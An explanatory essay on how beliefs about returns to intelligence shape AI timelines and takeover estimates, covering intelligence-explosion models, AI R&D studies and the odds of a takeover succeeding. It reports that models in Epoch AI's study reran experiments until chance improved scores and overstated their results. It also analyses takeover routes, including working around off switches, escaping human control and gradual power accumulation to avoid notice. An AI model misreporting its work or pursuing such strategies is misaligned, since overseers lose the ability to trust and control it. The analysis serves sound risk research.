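# Returns to intelligence: how beliefs about them shape AI timelines and estimates of AI takeover

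## What "returns to intelligence" means

Returns to intelligence are the extra results an agent gets from thinking better, all else equal. The phrase comes from economics, where the return to labor or land is the output added by one more worker or acre. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applied the idea to AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wanted people to routinely ask how much greater intelligence would help with a given task, and how soon. He drew a comparison with an air force, which needs planes as well as pilots and gains little from hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes.

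People who would answer "a great deal, and soon" for most tasks tend to expect AI to transform the world quickly, and to worry that AI systems could take control of it. Those who would answer "less than you might think" tend to expect slower change and less danger. When the two groups argue, they often mean different things by the words in the question.

### The main terms

Intelligence here means a general ability to solve problems by reasoning, learning and planning, which is close to Amodei's usage. Power is the ability to change the world as one wants, including against opposition. The formal treatment in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) shows that the everyday concept of power is looser, since it can mean either having more options or being able to bring about the outcomes one wants. When two agents want incompatible things, having many options does not help an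 agent that cannot get the outcome it wants.

A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated milestone, which may be an ability or an impact. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses ability milestones. In it, "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) means a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) means one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all of them. One impact milestone is transformative impact, a change in the economy and technology at least as large as the industrial revolution.

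Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He considers separately what such a system would do to the world in the five to ten years after it arrives. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), in which he turns from AI's benefits to its dangers, uses the same definition.

Takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against people's wishes. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to impose one's will on everyone else. Either can happen without the other. A government or company could hold a decisive strategic advantage, and many AI systems could gain control together without any one of them being far ahead.

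### What thinking can turn into

An agent can use its thinking to think better, to build technology, or to gain power over other agents. People often conflate these uses when they argue about AI, but evidence about one is only weak evidence about the others.

The return on cognitive reinvestment is how much an AI's thinking can improve AI's own ability to think. Human researchers already use their own thinking to improve AI. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system of 2012, has fallen about threefold a year since then. AI systems now contribute to this work. The report lists, among other results, an AI that evolved faster ways to multiply matrices, the operation that makes up most of a neural network's computation.

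Amodei's example of turning thinking into technology is CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the part of the bacterial immune system it relies on, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realize that it could edit genes in general. He takes the delay as a sign of high returns to intelligence, because the facts were available but nobody had connected them. He adds that a small number of researchers make most such discoveries, often the same people several times, which looks more like skill than luck. He thinks more talented researchers could raise the rate of these discoveries tenfold or more.

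Hindsight makes this argument look somewhat stronger than it is. In 1990, CRISPR was one curiosity among thousands, and a cleverer biologist might still have had to test many of the others. Amodei also gives particle physics as a field where greater intelligence might not help much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner, because physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them.

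In software security, thinking can turn into power over other agents. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI that found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them. Such flaws let someone with limited access to a computer take fuller control of it. An attacker who found them first would gain power over other people's machines, and a defender removes that power by patching them. The return to intelligence therefore depends on how well the other side thinks, unlike the return to studying genes or particles.

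Returns could easily be large for one use and small for another. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but he also expects data, experiments and other limiting factors to hold back what the better AI achieves outside the computer. Conversely, technology could change a great deal even if AI systems stopped getting smarter tomorrow, because they could do more thinking as the computing cost of running them fell. If that cost kept falling fourfold a year, which Genewein and colleagues consider a conservative estimate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A system that excelled at both research and engineering might still have no special talent for getting people to do what it wants, a point the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel stresses in *The mistake of conflating intelligence*.

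### The shape of the curve

The marginal return is the extra achievement from one more step in ability. It may grow, stay the same or shrink as ability rises. In the table's invented example, an agent's ability rises in equal steps and its achievement starts at 1.

| Step in ability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating returns | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Proportional returns | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
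| Flattening returns | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 |

The last step adds 8 on the accelerating curve, 1 on the proportional curve and about 0.06 on the flattening curve, which never reaches 2. But the accelerating and proportional curves are identical for the first two steps. Someone who had seen only those steps could not tell the two curves apart, and people arguing about AI are in a similar position. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that real-world reasoning follows the flattening curve, partly because noisy data about chaotic processes can yield only so much insight, whoever studies it.

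The curve's shape also depends on whether ability is plotted against compute or time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3, rounded down). If each further unit of ability takes ten times as much compute, returns to compute diminish severely, but ability still rises by one unit a year. If ability instead grows in proportion to compute, it grows tenfold a year.

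Better AI could speed up AI research, and this feedback loop could produce even faster growth. If the first doubling of ability took twelve months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. No physical process does this, and growth usually follows an S-shaped curve that levels off when it reaches some limit. Nobody knows at what point this would happen in AI research.

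A flat curve can also reflect either of two different beliefs: that intelligence has a low ceiling, so machines will never be much smarter than people, or that machines can become much smarter but will gain little by it. A machine that outthought every human expert would refute the first belief but not the second.

Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least when many systems work together. They also argue that a superintelligent system would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Experiments on organisms or societies have to run in real time, building things takes time and energy, and imperfect measurements limit what anyone can predict. They concede that these limits do not show whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is achievable.

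The AI Futures Project, a research group that expects very fast AI progress, makes a sharper case against a ceiling on intelligence at the human level. It points out that the fastest human runs at about 25 miles an hour, and nobody would conclude that nothing can move faster. This is a good argument against the ceiling, but how much an AI would gain from being more intelligent than humans is a separate question.

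### Is "superintelligence" a coherent idea?

Some critics reject the question's premise. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) treat AI as a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. They call superintelligent AI "incoherent as usually conceptualized". The usual picture ranks species along a line of intelligence and puts future AI far beyond humans, but they argue that intelligence has no good definition that works across species, let alone a one-dimensional scale. In their view, AI's effects depend on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment.

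Much of this argument depends on people's use of tools. In a later guide to the essay, on their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that human intelligence is special because of people's mastery of tools, not because of their biology. AI is one of those tools, so progress in AI will often increase what people can do too. Human ability is therefore not a fixed level against which to compare AI.

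The AI Futures Project replies with a joke from *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017). The paper uses the standard arguments against superintelligence to "prove" that no machine could ever be larger than a person. It argues that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because nobody has specified whether it refers to height, volume, weight or perhaps the logarithm of girth times the square of height. It also argues that humans have no maximum size, since they can always stand on a chair or put on a thick sweater, and that a human and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone.

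Some comparisons of intelligence are clear even though others may have no answer, and the same is true of size. A jumbo jet is larger than a human, but it's unclear whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is, to use an example from the AI Futures Project. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored this would make poor predictions about both Mozart and the shrew.

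This seems right, because a quantity can have many dimensions and unclear boundaries and still support a confident comparison if the gap is large on nearly every dimension. But it is less certain whether AI will be like the jet or the snake. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's category of "savant" AI, which is superhuman in some areas and far below human ability in others. Such a system might have no overall rank, however impressive it was.

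The joke about humans and machines together also works less well for thinking than for size, because adding a person to a machine always adds bulk but may not add insight. Genewein and colleagues consider defining superintelligence as a system that performs virtually the same with or without help from a large group of people. They instead require an ASI to at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. Fixing the year prevents better tools from raising the human benchmark.

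A threshold like that makes it hard to argue that the idea is incoherent. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about power still holds, though, because we can know that a jet is larger than a person without knowing what the jet can do. But their definition of power as the ability to modify one's environment leaves out the ability to prevail over others who want to prevent the change, which a takeover would require.

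### A definition that leaves the question open

Many researchers define intelligence as success at achieving goals. The best-known formal version, the Legg-Hutter score, averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones. Genewein and colleagues use it as loose inspiration for their definitions. It is a reasonable way to rank agents in general, but it causes trouble in an argument about returns. If intelligence simply is success at achieving goals, then more intelligence brings more success by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The skeptic has not lost the argument at that point, because the real disagreement has only moved to whether anyone can build a machine that is "intelligent" in this sense. (Even then, a higher average guarantees nothing about any single task, such as curing a disease or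 winning a war.)

Defining intelligence by success also counts things as intelligent when they do no thinking. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* gives the example of a rock with the goal of behaving like a rock, which would achieve that goal almost everywhere and so would have to count as superintelligent. Switching between definitions is another risk. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses three different conceptions of intelligence, including the ability to do the cognitive tasks that humans do and a quantity measurable along a single dimension. Evidence that AI can do those tasks does not show that such a quantity exists.

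Estimating the returns to intelligence requires a measure of intelligence that does not already include what it achieves. Luuk (2026) proposes one in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Two systems with the same knowledge and the same amount of compute each propose a ranked list of hypotheses for an experiment to check. The more intelligent system is the one whose hypotheses pass more often, with extra credit for those near the top of its list. Luuk counts information that a system can already read as knowledge, and the actions that it can carry out as control, so a system that steals a password gains control without becoming more intelligent. What an agent achieves in the world depends on its intelligence, knowledge and control, so how much intelligence contributes remains an open question.

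Luuk then builds a simple model of that contribution. An agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis to test from a pool in which a fraction *r* are productive. With probability *β*, which represents its intelligence, it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of a productive pick is *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*. If half the pool is productive, an agent with *β* = 0.9 has a 0.95 chance and one with *β* = 0.1 has a 0.55 chance, so the smarter agent is only about 1.7 times as fast. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, it is 4.8 times as fast, and if one in a hundred is, 8.3 times. The advantage can never exceed 9, the ratio of the two values of *β*.

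In Luuk's fuller simulations, the same gap in intelligence produced a 1.8-fold speed-up with no dud hypotheses and an 8.9-fold speed-up with nine duds for every real candidate. Good judgment therefore helped more when most of the ideas were bad. The cap comes from the model's setup and is not a finding about AI. The model treats intelligence as a probability, which cannot exceed 1, and the agent uses it only to choose from a pool of hypotheses it is given. An agent that thought of a hypothesis outside the pool, or of a quicker way to test those in it, could exceed the cap.

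## How one belief moves both timelines and takeover risk

AI systems can help make their successors smarter, and people may resist what those systems do. Forecasters of AI have to consider both possibilities, but Luuk's model leaves them out. Both matter to the arguments that high returns to intelligence imply short timelines and a high risk of takeover.

### Premise by premise

Suppose "capable AI" means AI that can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. The argument for short timelines then goes like this:

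1. AI systems can do useful AI research, and the better they get, the more they speed it up.
2. Capable AI therefore arrives sooner than it would if people did all the research.
3. Capable AI develops new technology much faster than human researchers do.
4. Transformative impact therefore follows soon after capable AI.

Premise 1 is about returns on cognitive reinvestment, and premise 3 is about returns in technology. The argument for a high risk of takeover draws on both:

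1. At some point a capable AI will try to gain control against people's wishes.
2. Because it thinks better than its opponents, it will have better plans and better technology.
3. Because AI improves quickly, people will have little time to notice the danger and respond.
4. The attempt therefore has a good chance of success.

The first premise of this second argument depends on what goals AI systems end up with, not on returns to intelligence. A very capable system might do as people ask. The chance of a takeover is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds, and high returns mainly raise the chance of success. They may also make an attempt somewhat more likely, since fast progress leaves developers less time to find and correct bad goals.

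### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that its designs would unquestionably set off an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky treated this as an open question of how much further improvement each improvement in thinking makes possible.

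He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. If *k* is 0.5, one neutron leads to half a neutron on average, then a quarter, and the total never exceeds 2. At 0.9, the total approaches 10. Once *k* passes 1, the total grows without limit unless something intervenes.

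Fermi's pile reached a *k* of 1.0006. Its output doubled every two minutes and had grown about 16,000-fold when the team shut it down after 28 minutes. Growth was this slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge at once, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The time each round takes therefore matters as much as *k*. An AI that needs a new chip factory for each improvement has to wait years between rounds, while one that can rewrite its own software might wait days.

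In one of Yudkowsky's three scenarios, the "fizzle", *k* is below 1. Many computing problems require exponentially more work for each equal step in performance, so the return on work *w* grows only like its logarithm. If *w* is a million, its base-10 logarithm is 6, and adding those 6 units back into the work raises the result to about 6.000003. In this scenario, engineers can build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it achieves less than he did because the easy discoveries have already been made. A million such machines achieve only slightly more than one, and hiring people is cheaper.

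If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is "combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades by reinvesting what clever people produce, and on this view AI joins in without changing the pattern. Any single AI contributes little compared with billions of people, so growth speeds up gradually. Growth could still become very fast. The economist Robin Hanson, whose views roughly match this scenario, predicted that the economy's doubling time would eventually fall to between a month and a year. The disruption would be enormous, but people would have some chance to react.

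The "explosion" requires *k* far above 1 and short rounds. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*, so gains in thinking did not become exponentially harder. People then invented farming, science and computers, even though they could not enlarge or speed up their own brains as an AI could. In the scenario, an AI rewrites its software, buys or steals computing power, works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from laboratories, and uses them to build molecular factories.

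Human brains may be no larger because more intelligence was no longer worth the extra calories and harder births. A data center has neither problem, so even a real plateau in evolution would be weak evidence about machines. As for the protein step, DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialized program, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020 without a prior intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky stressed that he was not arguing from the analogy, and that his scenarios were points on a spectrum that merged several separate questions. He also noted that the analogy fails where an AI with a goal may look for a way around an obstacle, since uranium bricks do not resist a control rod. His scenarios matter for both timelines and takeover risk because a higher *k* brings capable AI sooner and shorter rounds leave people less time to respond.

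### Fast is different from fastest

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a simple formula for the same feedback loop. Ben Hoffman generalizes it in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, where a system with intelligence *I* improves at a rate proportional to *I* raised to the power *α*. The exponent measures how much being smarter helps with getting smarter, after allowing for the growing difficulty of each step. It also determines how long each doubling of intelligence takes compared with the one before.

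| *α* | Growth | Each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant | 2 times as long as the last |
| 0.5 | Polynomial | 1.4 times as long |
| 1 | Exponential | As long as the last |
| 2 | Runaway | Half as long |

Many people who worry about takeover expect a single AI to pull ahead of all the others, because a small lead in a compounding process becomes a large one. Hoffman objects that this follows only if self-improvement is the fastest way for an AI to improve, not just a fast one. If an AI could improve faster by selling its work and buying what it needs, its progress would depend on everyone else's, and rivals could buy the same things.

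In his model, an AI's intelligence depends on the software it writes for itself and the hardware it has to buy. When the two matter equally, the AI does best by spending half its effort on improving its software and half on earning money for hardware, whether hardware is cheap or expensive. Growth can still be exponential or faster, so the objection does little to lengthen timelines. It mainly weakens the argument for takeover risk, because an AI that has to trade for half of what it needs leaves records and depends on suppliers.

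How much this helps depends on secrecy. If developers share or license their algorithms, anyone can assemble a leading AI and a single winner is unlikely. Hoffman concedes that the leading project could get well ahead if developers keep their algorithms secret. Today's companies buy much of their hardware but guard their methods closely, so they fit the second case better.

### Can AI improve AI yet?

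The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI systems could invent a way to train AI (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave 3,000 hours of AI-chip time each to two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, neither of which had internet access. Each model had to invent a method that beat a strong existing one for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

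Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both overstated the success and originality of their results in their write-ups. Two newer models still could not match the human method, even though their training data probably included the human paper. Owen and Bye infer that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as having them.

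The comparison was demanding because Epoch AI chose a human idea that had worked, while many of human researchers' ideas fail. It also covered just one invention. Sol does better when it has less to invent. For example, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had it post-train a smaller model by itself from a loosely worded instruction.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead measured how much AI speeds up a company that also employs human researchers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to the company's internal data. It found that Anthropic's AI had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" stands for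 recursive self-improvement.) Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress takes about ten times as much work from researchers. Researchers produce better algorithms, but AI also improves through bigger training runs, so algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor increases, doubling the output takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easier improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up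 at about twelve times.

Ten times the research labor gives about twice the progress, so returns diminish sharply. An intelligence explosion is still possible, because AI labor can grow very quickly. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The loop accelerates only if the three together are strong enough. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. A twofold speed-up from labor alone also shows that a fixed supply of computing power does not yet cancel out extra labor, though it could later. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but thinks progress may or may not keep accelerating after that.

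Judgment may be what AI models lack. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In *AI Takeoff*, a forecast posted by ronbodkin (2026), AI researchers need to judge whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, and whether a better score reflects anything of real value. If both kinds of judgment improve quickly, the forecast has AI outperforming top experts in June 2027. If judgment about real value improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029.

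### How many years of progress fit into one

Those dates are for when AI gains an ability, and its impact on the world could follow soon or long afterwards. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* points out that how fast AI's effects grow depends much more on bottlenecks and on how people deploy AI.

Cotra argued in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026) that this wait is central to many disputes about risk. Many people who are relaxed about AI now expect human-level systems within ten years, so they no longer disagree much with worried people about that date, but they do disagree about what happens next. She suggests measuring this by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. If AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in these fields in 2028, how many years of progress, at the pace of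 the last two decades, would each calendar year then bring?

On the fastest view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology barely changes, and then produces centuries' worth of inventions within months, weeks or even days. On a slower view, the feedback loop has to include robots, factories and chip production, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. Many skeptics expect a modest speed-up or none. They think automated research might only offset a slowdown that would otherwise have occurred.

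Cotra points out that the answer also resolves much of the disagreement about power. If a country's six-month lead in AI gave it a lead of centuries in weapons, it would probably have a decisive strategic advantage. An AI that could easily design a deadly plague, and machines to keep itself running afterward, would not need people. These outcomes require extremely fast technological progress. To make two centuries of progress in six months, technology would have to advance 400 times as fast as it does now.

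*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, argues for a less extreme speed-up, with a century of progress in under a decade. The paper estimates that the amount of research the world's AI systems can do grows about 25-fold each year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Once AI and human research effort were equal, the total would grow about 13-fold in a year.

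Multiplying research effort speeds up technology by a smaller factor. Cotra roughly estimates that ten times the labor doubles progress in AI research. If the same ratio held for physical technology, a tenfold speed-up would take about 2,000 times the labor, which growth of 25-fold a year would supply in under two and a half years. Returns could easily be lower for work that depends on slow experiments, and the Forethought paper itself predicts smaller gains in such work, including drug development, than in mathematics or computer science.

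The paper also explains why speed is dangerous even if no AI is hostile. Technology would speed up, but human thought, conversation and elections would not. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. AI advisers could help, but people would still have to understand and trust their advice.

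### Three forecasts

In an invented example, Ana, Omar and Ruth all expect capable AI in 3 years and define transformative impact as 50 years of technological progress at today's pace. They also agree on a 20% chance that an AI will attempt a takeover. They disagree about how much capable AI would speed up technological progress and whether an attempt would succeed.

| | Ana | Omar | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
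| Years until capable AI | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Speed-up of technology | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| Years until transformative impact | 4 | 8 | 28 |
| Chance of an attempt | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 60% | 15% | 1% |
| Chance of takeover | 12% | 3% | 0.2% |

The 3 years reflect a belief about returns on reinvestment, together with guesses about investment and computing power. The speed-up reflects a belief about returns in technology. Fifty years of progress take one year at Ana's speed, 5 at Omar's and 25 at Ruth's. The three chose to define transformative impact as 50 years of progress. If they had chosen 10 years instead, Ruth would expect transformative impact in 8 years, as Omar does now.

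The 20% reflects a belief about AI's goals and how well developers can control them. Only the chance of success reflects a belief about how much power over others intelligence brings, which includes how much time people have to respond. The speed-up makes each person's chance of success plausible but doesn't determine it. If governments needed two years to agree on a response, technology would advance by 100 years in that time on Ana's view, 20 on Omar's and 4 on Ruth's. But Ana could still believe that people would notice an attempt early and shut the system down, in which case her 60% would be far too high.

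Ana's estimate of the risk is 60 times Ruth's, although they agree on when capable AI will arrive and how likely it is to attempt a takeover. Real disagreements are probably wider, because people also tend to disagree about the numbers that the example holds fixed. Cotra notes that people who expect a smaller speed-up probably also expect capable AI to arrive later. If Ruth also thought that slow progress would let developers correct most bad goals, and therefore put the chance of a takeover attempt at 5%, her estimate would fall to 0.05%.

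Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, defends a position like Ruth's on whether a takeover would succeed. Kaveh, a physicist, accepts that machines could surpass the best humans at almost everything, but argues that moving the materials for a machine civilization around the world would take a long time and that a coordinated attack would be very hard to prepare in secret. In Kaveh's view, writers who imagine an easy takeover treat the physical world like a chess game, which the better thinker can count on winning.

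The example also shows why the same news can alarm one person and leave another calm. If METR's findings persuaded all three that capable AI would arrive in 1 year instead of 3, Ana's date for transformative impact would move from 4 years away to 2, while Ruth's would move only from 28 to 26. Neither would have a direct reason to change her estimate of whether a takeover would succeed. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) reports that after METR published its assessment, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, predicted very rapid progress and a potential takeover within 6 to 12 months. METR had measured the speed of AI research at one company. Whether that speed would lead to a takeover also depends on what an AI could do against people who resisted it.

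## Why a better planner is expected to win

People who expect an AI to prevail against resistance often admit that they don't know how it would do so. They argue that an agent that is much better at choosing actions will usually achieve its goals, whatever the details. Much of the evidence comes from games, where people have played against stronger machines for decades.

### Planning as search

Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) and the essays around it treat intelligence as a kind of search. An agent faces a huge number of possible outcomes, wants only a few of them, and looks for actions that lead to those few. His *Measuring Optimization Power* quantifies an agent's success by the fraction of all possible outcomes that the agent would like at least as much as the one it got. Each halving of that fraction counts as one bit of optimization power, so an agent with 20 bits can hit a target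 that chance would hit about once in a million tries.

For example, ten books can stand on a shelf in 3,628,800 different orders. Someone who wants them in alphabetical order and succeeds has exerted about 22 bits of optimization. Someone who would accept any of 1,000 orders needs only about 12. But the number of bits depends on how we describe the outcomes. If we record only which book comes first, there are ten outcomes, and the same work counts as only about 3 bits. The measure is therefore better for comparing agents on one task than for comparing them in general.

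Consequentialist planning means choosing actions by predicting their results and picking those that best serve a goal. A car's navigation program does this with roads. When the police close a bridge, the program drops every route that crosses it and picks the fastest remaining one. This requires no hostility toward the police and no special instruction about that bridge. People who worry about takeover expect a capable AI to work around a password, a safety rule or an off switch in the same way if it blocks the AI's goal.

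Suppose defenders have a 99% chance of blocking each route to a goal, independently of the others. A planner that can think of 10 routes has about a 10% chance that at least one is open. With 100 routes the chance is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. A better planner thinks of more routes, and it can also predict which one is open, so it doesn't give itself away by trying the others. But real routes often aren't independent. Cutting the power to a data center closes every route that depends on the computers inside, so one broad defense may block as many routes as hundreds of specific ones.

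AI systems already find strategies that people have missed. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that went against centuries of conventional wisdom about the game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the training behind such discoveries, which rewards whatever scores well, also produces exploits that meet a goal as stated but not as intended.

A planner also has reasons to gather resources, because most goals are easier to reach with more options. *Modeling AI Takeoff Scenarios*, by zrobertson466920, summarizes a mathematical version of this idea from Alex Turner and colleagues. Roughly, they define an agent's power in a situation as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose each outcome's value to the agent is a random number between 0 and 1. If the agent can reach only one outcome, it gets 0.5 on average.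 If it can choose the best of three, it gets 0.75, and with nine it gets 0.9. More options help with almost any goal, but in this example the benefit shrinks quickly, since the first two extra options add 0.25 and the next six add only 0.15. An agent with a modest goal might gain very little from controlling the world.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asked what it means to believe that the chess champion Garry Kasparov is a brilliant player. Yudkowsky could not predict Kasparov's moves. He could only look for the best move himself, so he would have guessed the same move for Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster. But because he believed Kasparov was brilliant, he could still predict that Kasparov would win.

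Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this to AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe intelligence as predicting and steering the world. They think it is easy to foresee that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, but impossible to foresee how. They compare humanity to the Aztecs, who could not have guessed from the sight of Spanish ships that the soldiers on board had guns. A superintelligence might similarly exploit something about nature or the human mind that people do not yet understand.

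*The Futility of Intelligence* suggests deleting the word "intelligence" from a claim to see whether the claim loses anything. "The AI will take over the world by using its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology" becomes "the AI will take over the world by inventing nanotechnology", and the second version needs just as much evidence about nanotechnology as the first. This is a fair objection to particular scenarios but a weaker one to the prediction about Kasparov, which doesn't depend on any particular plan.

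However, anyone who bets on Kasparov knows that he has beaten strong players many times under the same rules. There is no comparable record of superintelligent AI competing against humanity. The Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire is a poor substitute, since Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies and smallpox killed many of the defenders. People who make the argument therefore have to explain what better thinking would let an AI do.

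### Bostrom's superpowers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed six strategically important tasks and said that an AI has a "superpower" if it sufficiently excels at one of them. The reading guide *Superintelligence 8* summarizes his chapter.

| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself smarter |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
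| Social manipulation | Gaining support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing computing power and money, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force and other advanced technology |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to buy influence, services and hardware |

An AI would not need to start with all six. If it were extremely good at AI research, it could give itself social skills it lacked. A reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* suggested that an AI with great social skill could persuade human researchers to improve it, and that one good at hacking or business could pay them to do so.

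This makes the listed abilities more threatening together than any one of them alone, because defenders who guard against one may still be vulnerable to another. But any of these conversions could fail. Stolen money leads to better AI only if the people hired with it can find improvements, and a new weapon matters only if someone can build it in time.

### How a small edge adds up

Bostrom's superpowers belong to an AI that is far ahead. In a contest with many rounds, a much smaller advantage can be enough. Mathematicians study this with a problem called the gambler's ruin. Two players share *N* units of money. In each round the loser hands one unit to the winner, and they play until one of them has everything. If a player starts with *i* units, wins each round with probability *p* and loses it with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, the chance that this player ends up with everything is

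P = (1 − (q/p)^i) / (1 − (q/p)^N)

The formula comes from comparing neighboring positions. A player with *i* units will have *i* + 1 after the next round with probability *p*, and *i* − 1 with probability *q*. The chance of overall victory from *i* must therefore be the average of the chances from those two positions, weighted by *p* and *q*. This is true everywhere only if each extra starting unit adds *q*/*p* times as much to the chance as the unit before it. Adding up the first *i* of these gains, and dividing by the sum of all *N*, gives the formula. (When *p* is exactly one half, every unit adds the same amount and the chance is simply *i*/*N*.)

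The table shows some results with 100 units in total.

| Starting units | Chance of winning a round | Chance of winning everything | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 2,500 |
| 50 | 51% | 88% | 1,900 |
| 10 | 50% | 10% | 900 |
| 10 | 51% | 34% | 1,200 |
| 10 | 55% | 87% | 770 |

A player who wins 51% of rounds and starts with half the money ends up with all of it 88% of the time. Starting with only 10 of the 100 units, the player still wins 34% of the time, over three times as often as in a fair game. Raising the chance of winning each round to 55% brings this to 87%, so a few percentage points of skill make up for an opponent who starts with nine times as much money.

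The small edge takes many rounds to add up. At one round a day, the player with an 88% chance of winning would take over five years on average to win. If the players bet everything on a single round, the better one would win only 51% of the time. An AI with a slight advantage would therefore do better to accumulate power through thousands of small gains than to attempt a sudden coup, and the slow approach would give people longer to notice. A fast AI could shorten the wait by playing more rounds a day.

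The model also assumes that the edge stays constant. Suppose the weaker player learned to match the stronger one after 100 rounds. If the stronger player began with 50 units and won 51% of those rounds, it would have about 52 units on average, and only a 52% chance of going on to win everything. If an AI could instead spend its winnings on getting smarter, its edge would grow and the formula would understate its chances.

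In the model, the rounds are independent, so losing one round means losing only one unit. But if people caught an AI stealing money, it might lose all access to computers. If each secret step had a 1% chance of exposing the whole scheme, the scheme would stay secret through 100 steps only 37% of the time.

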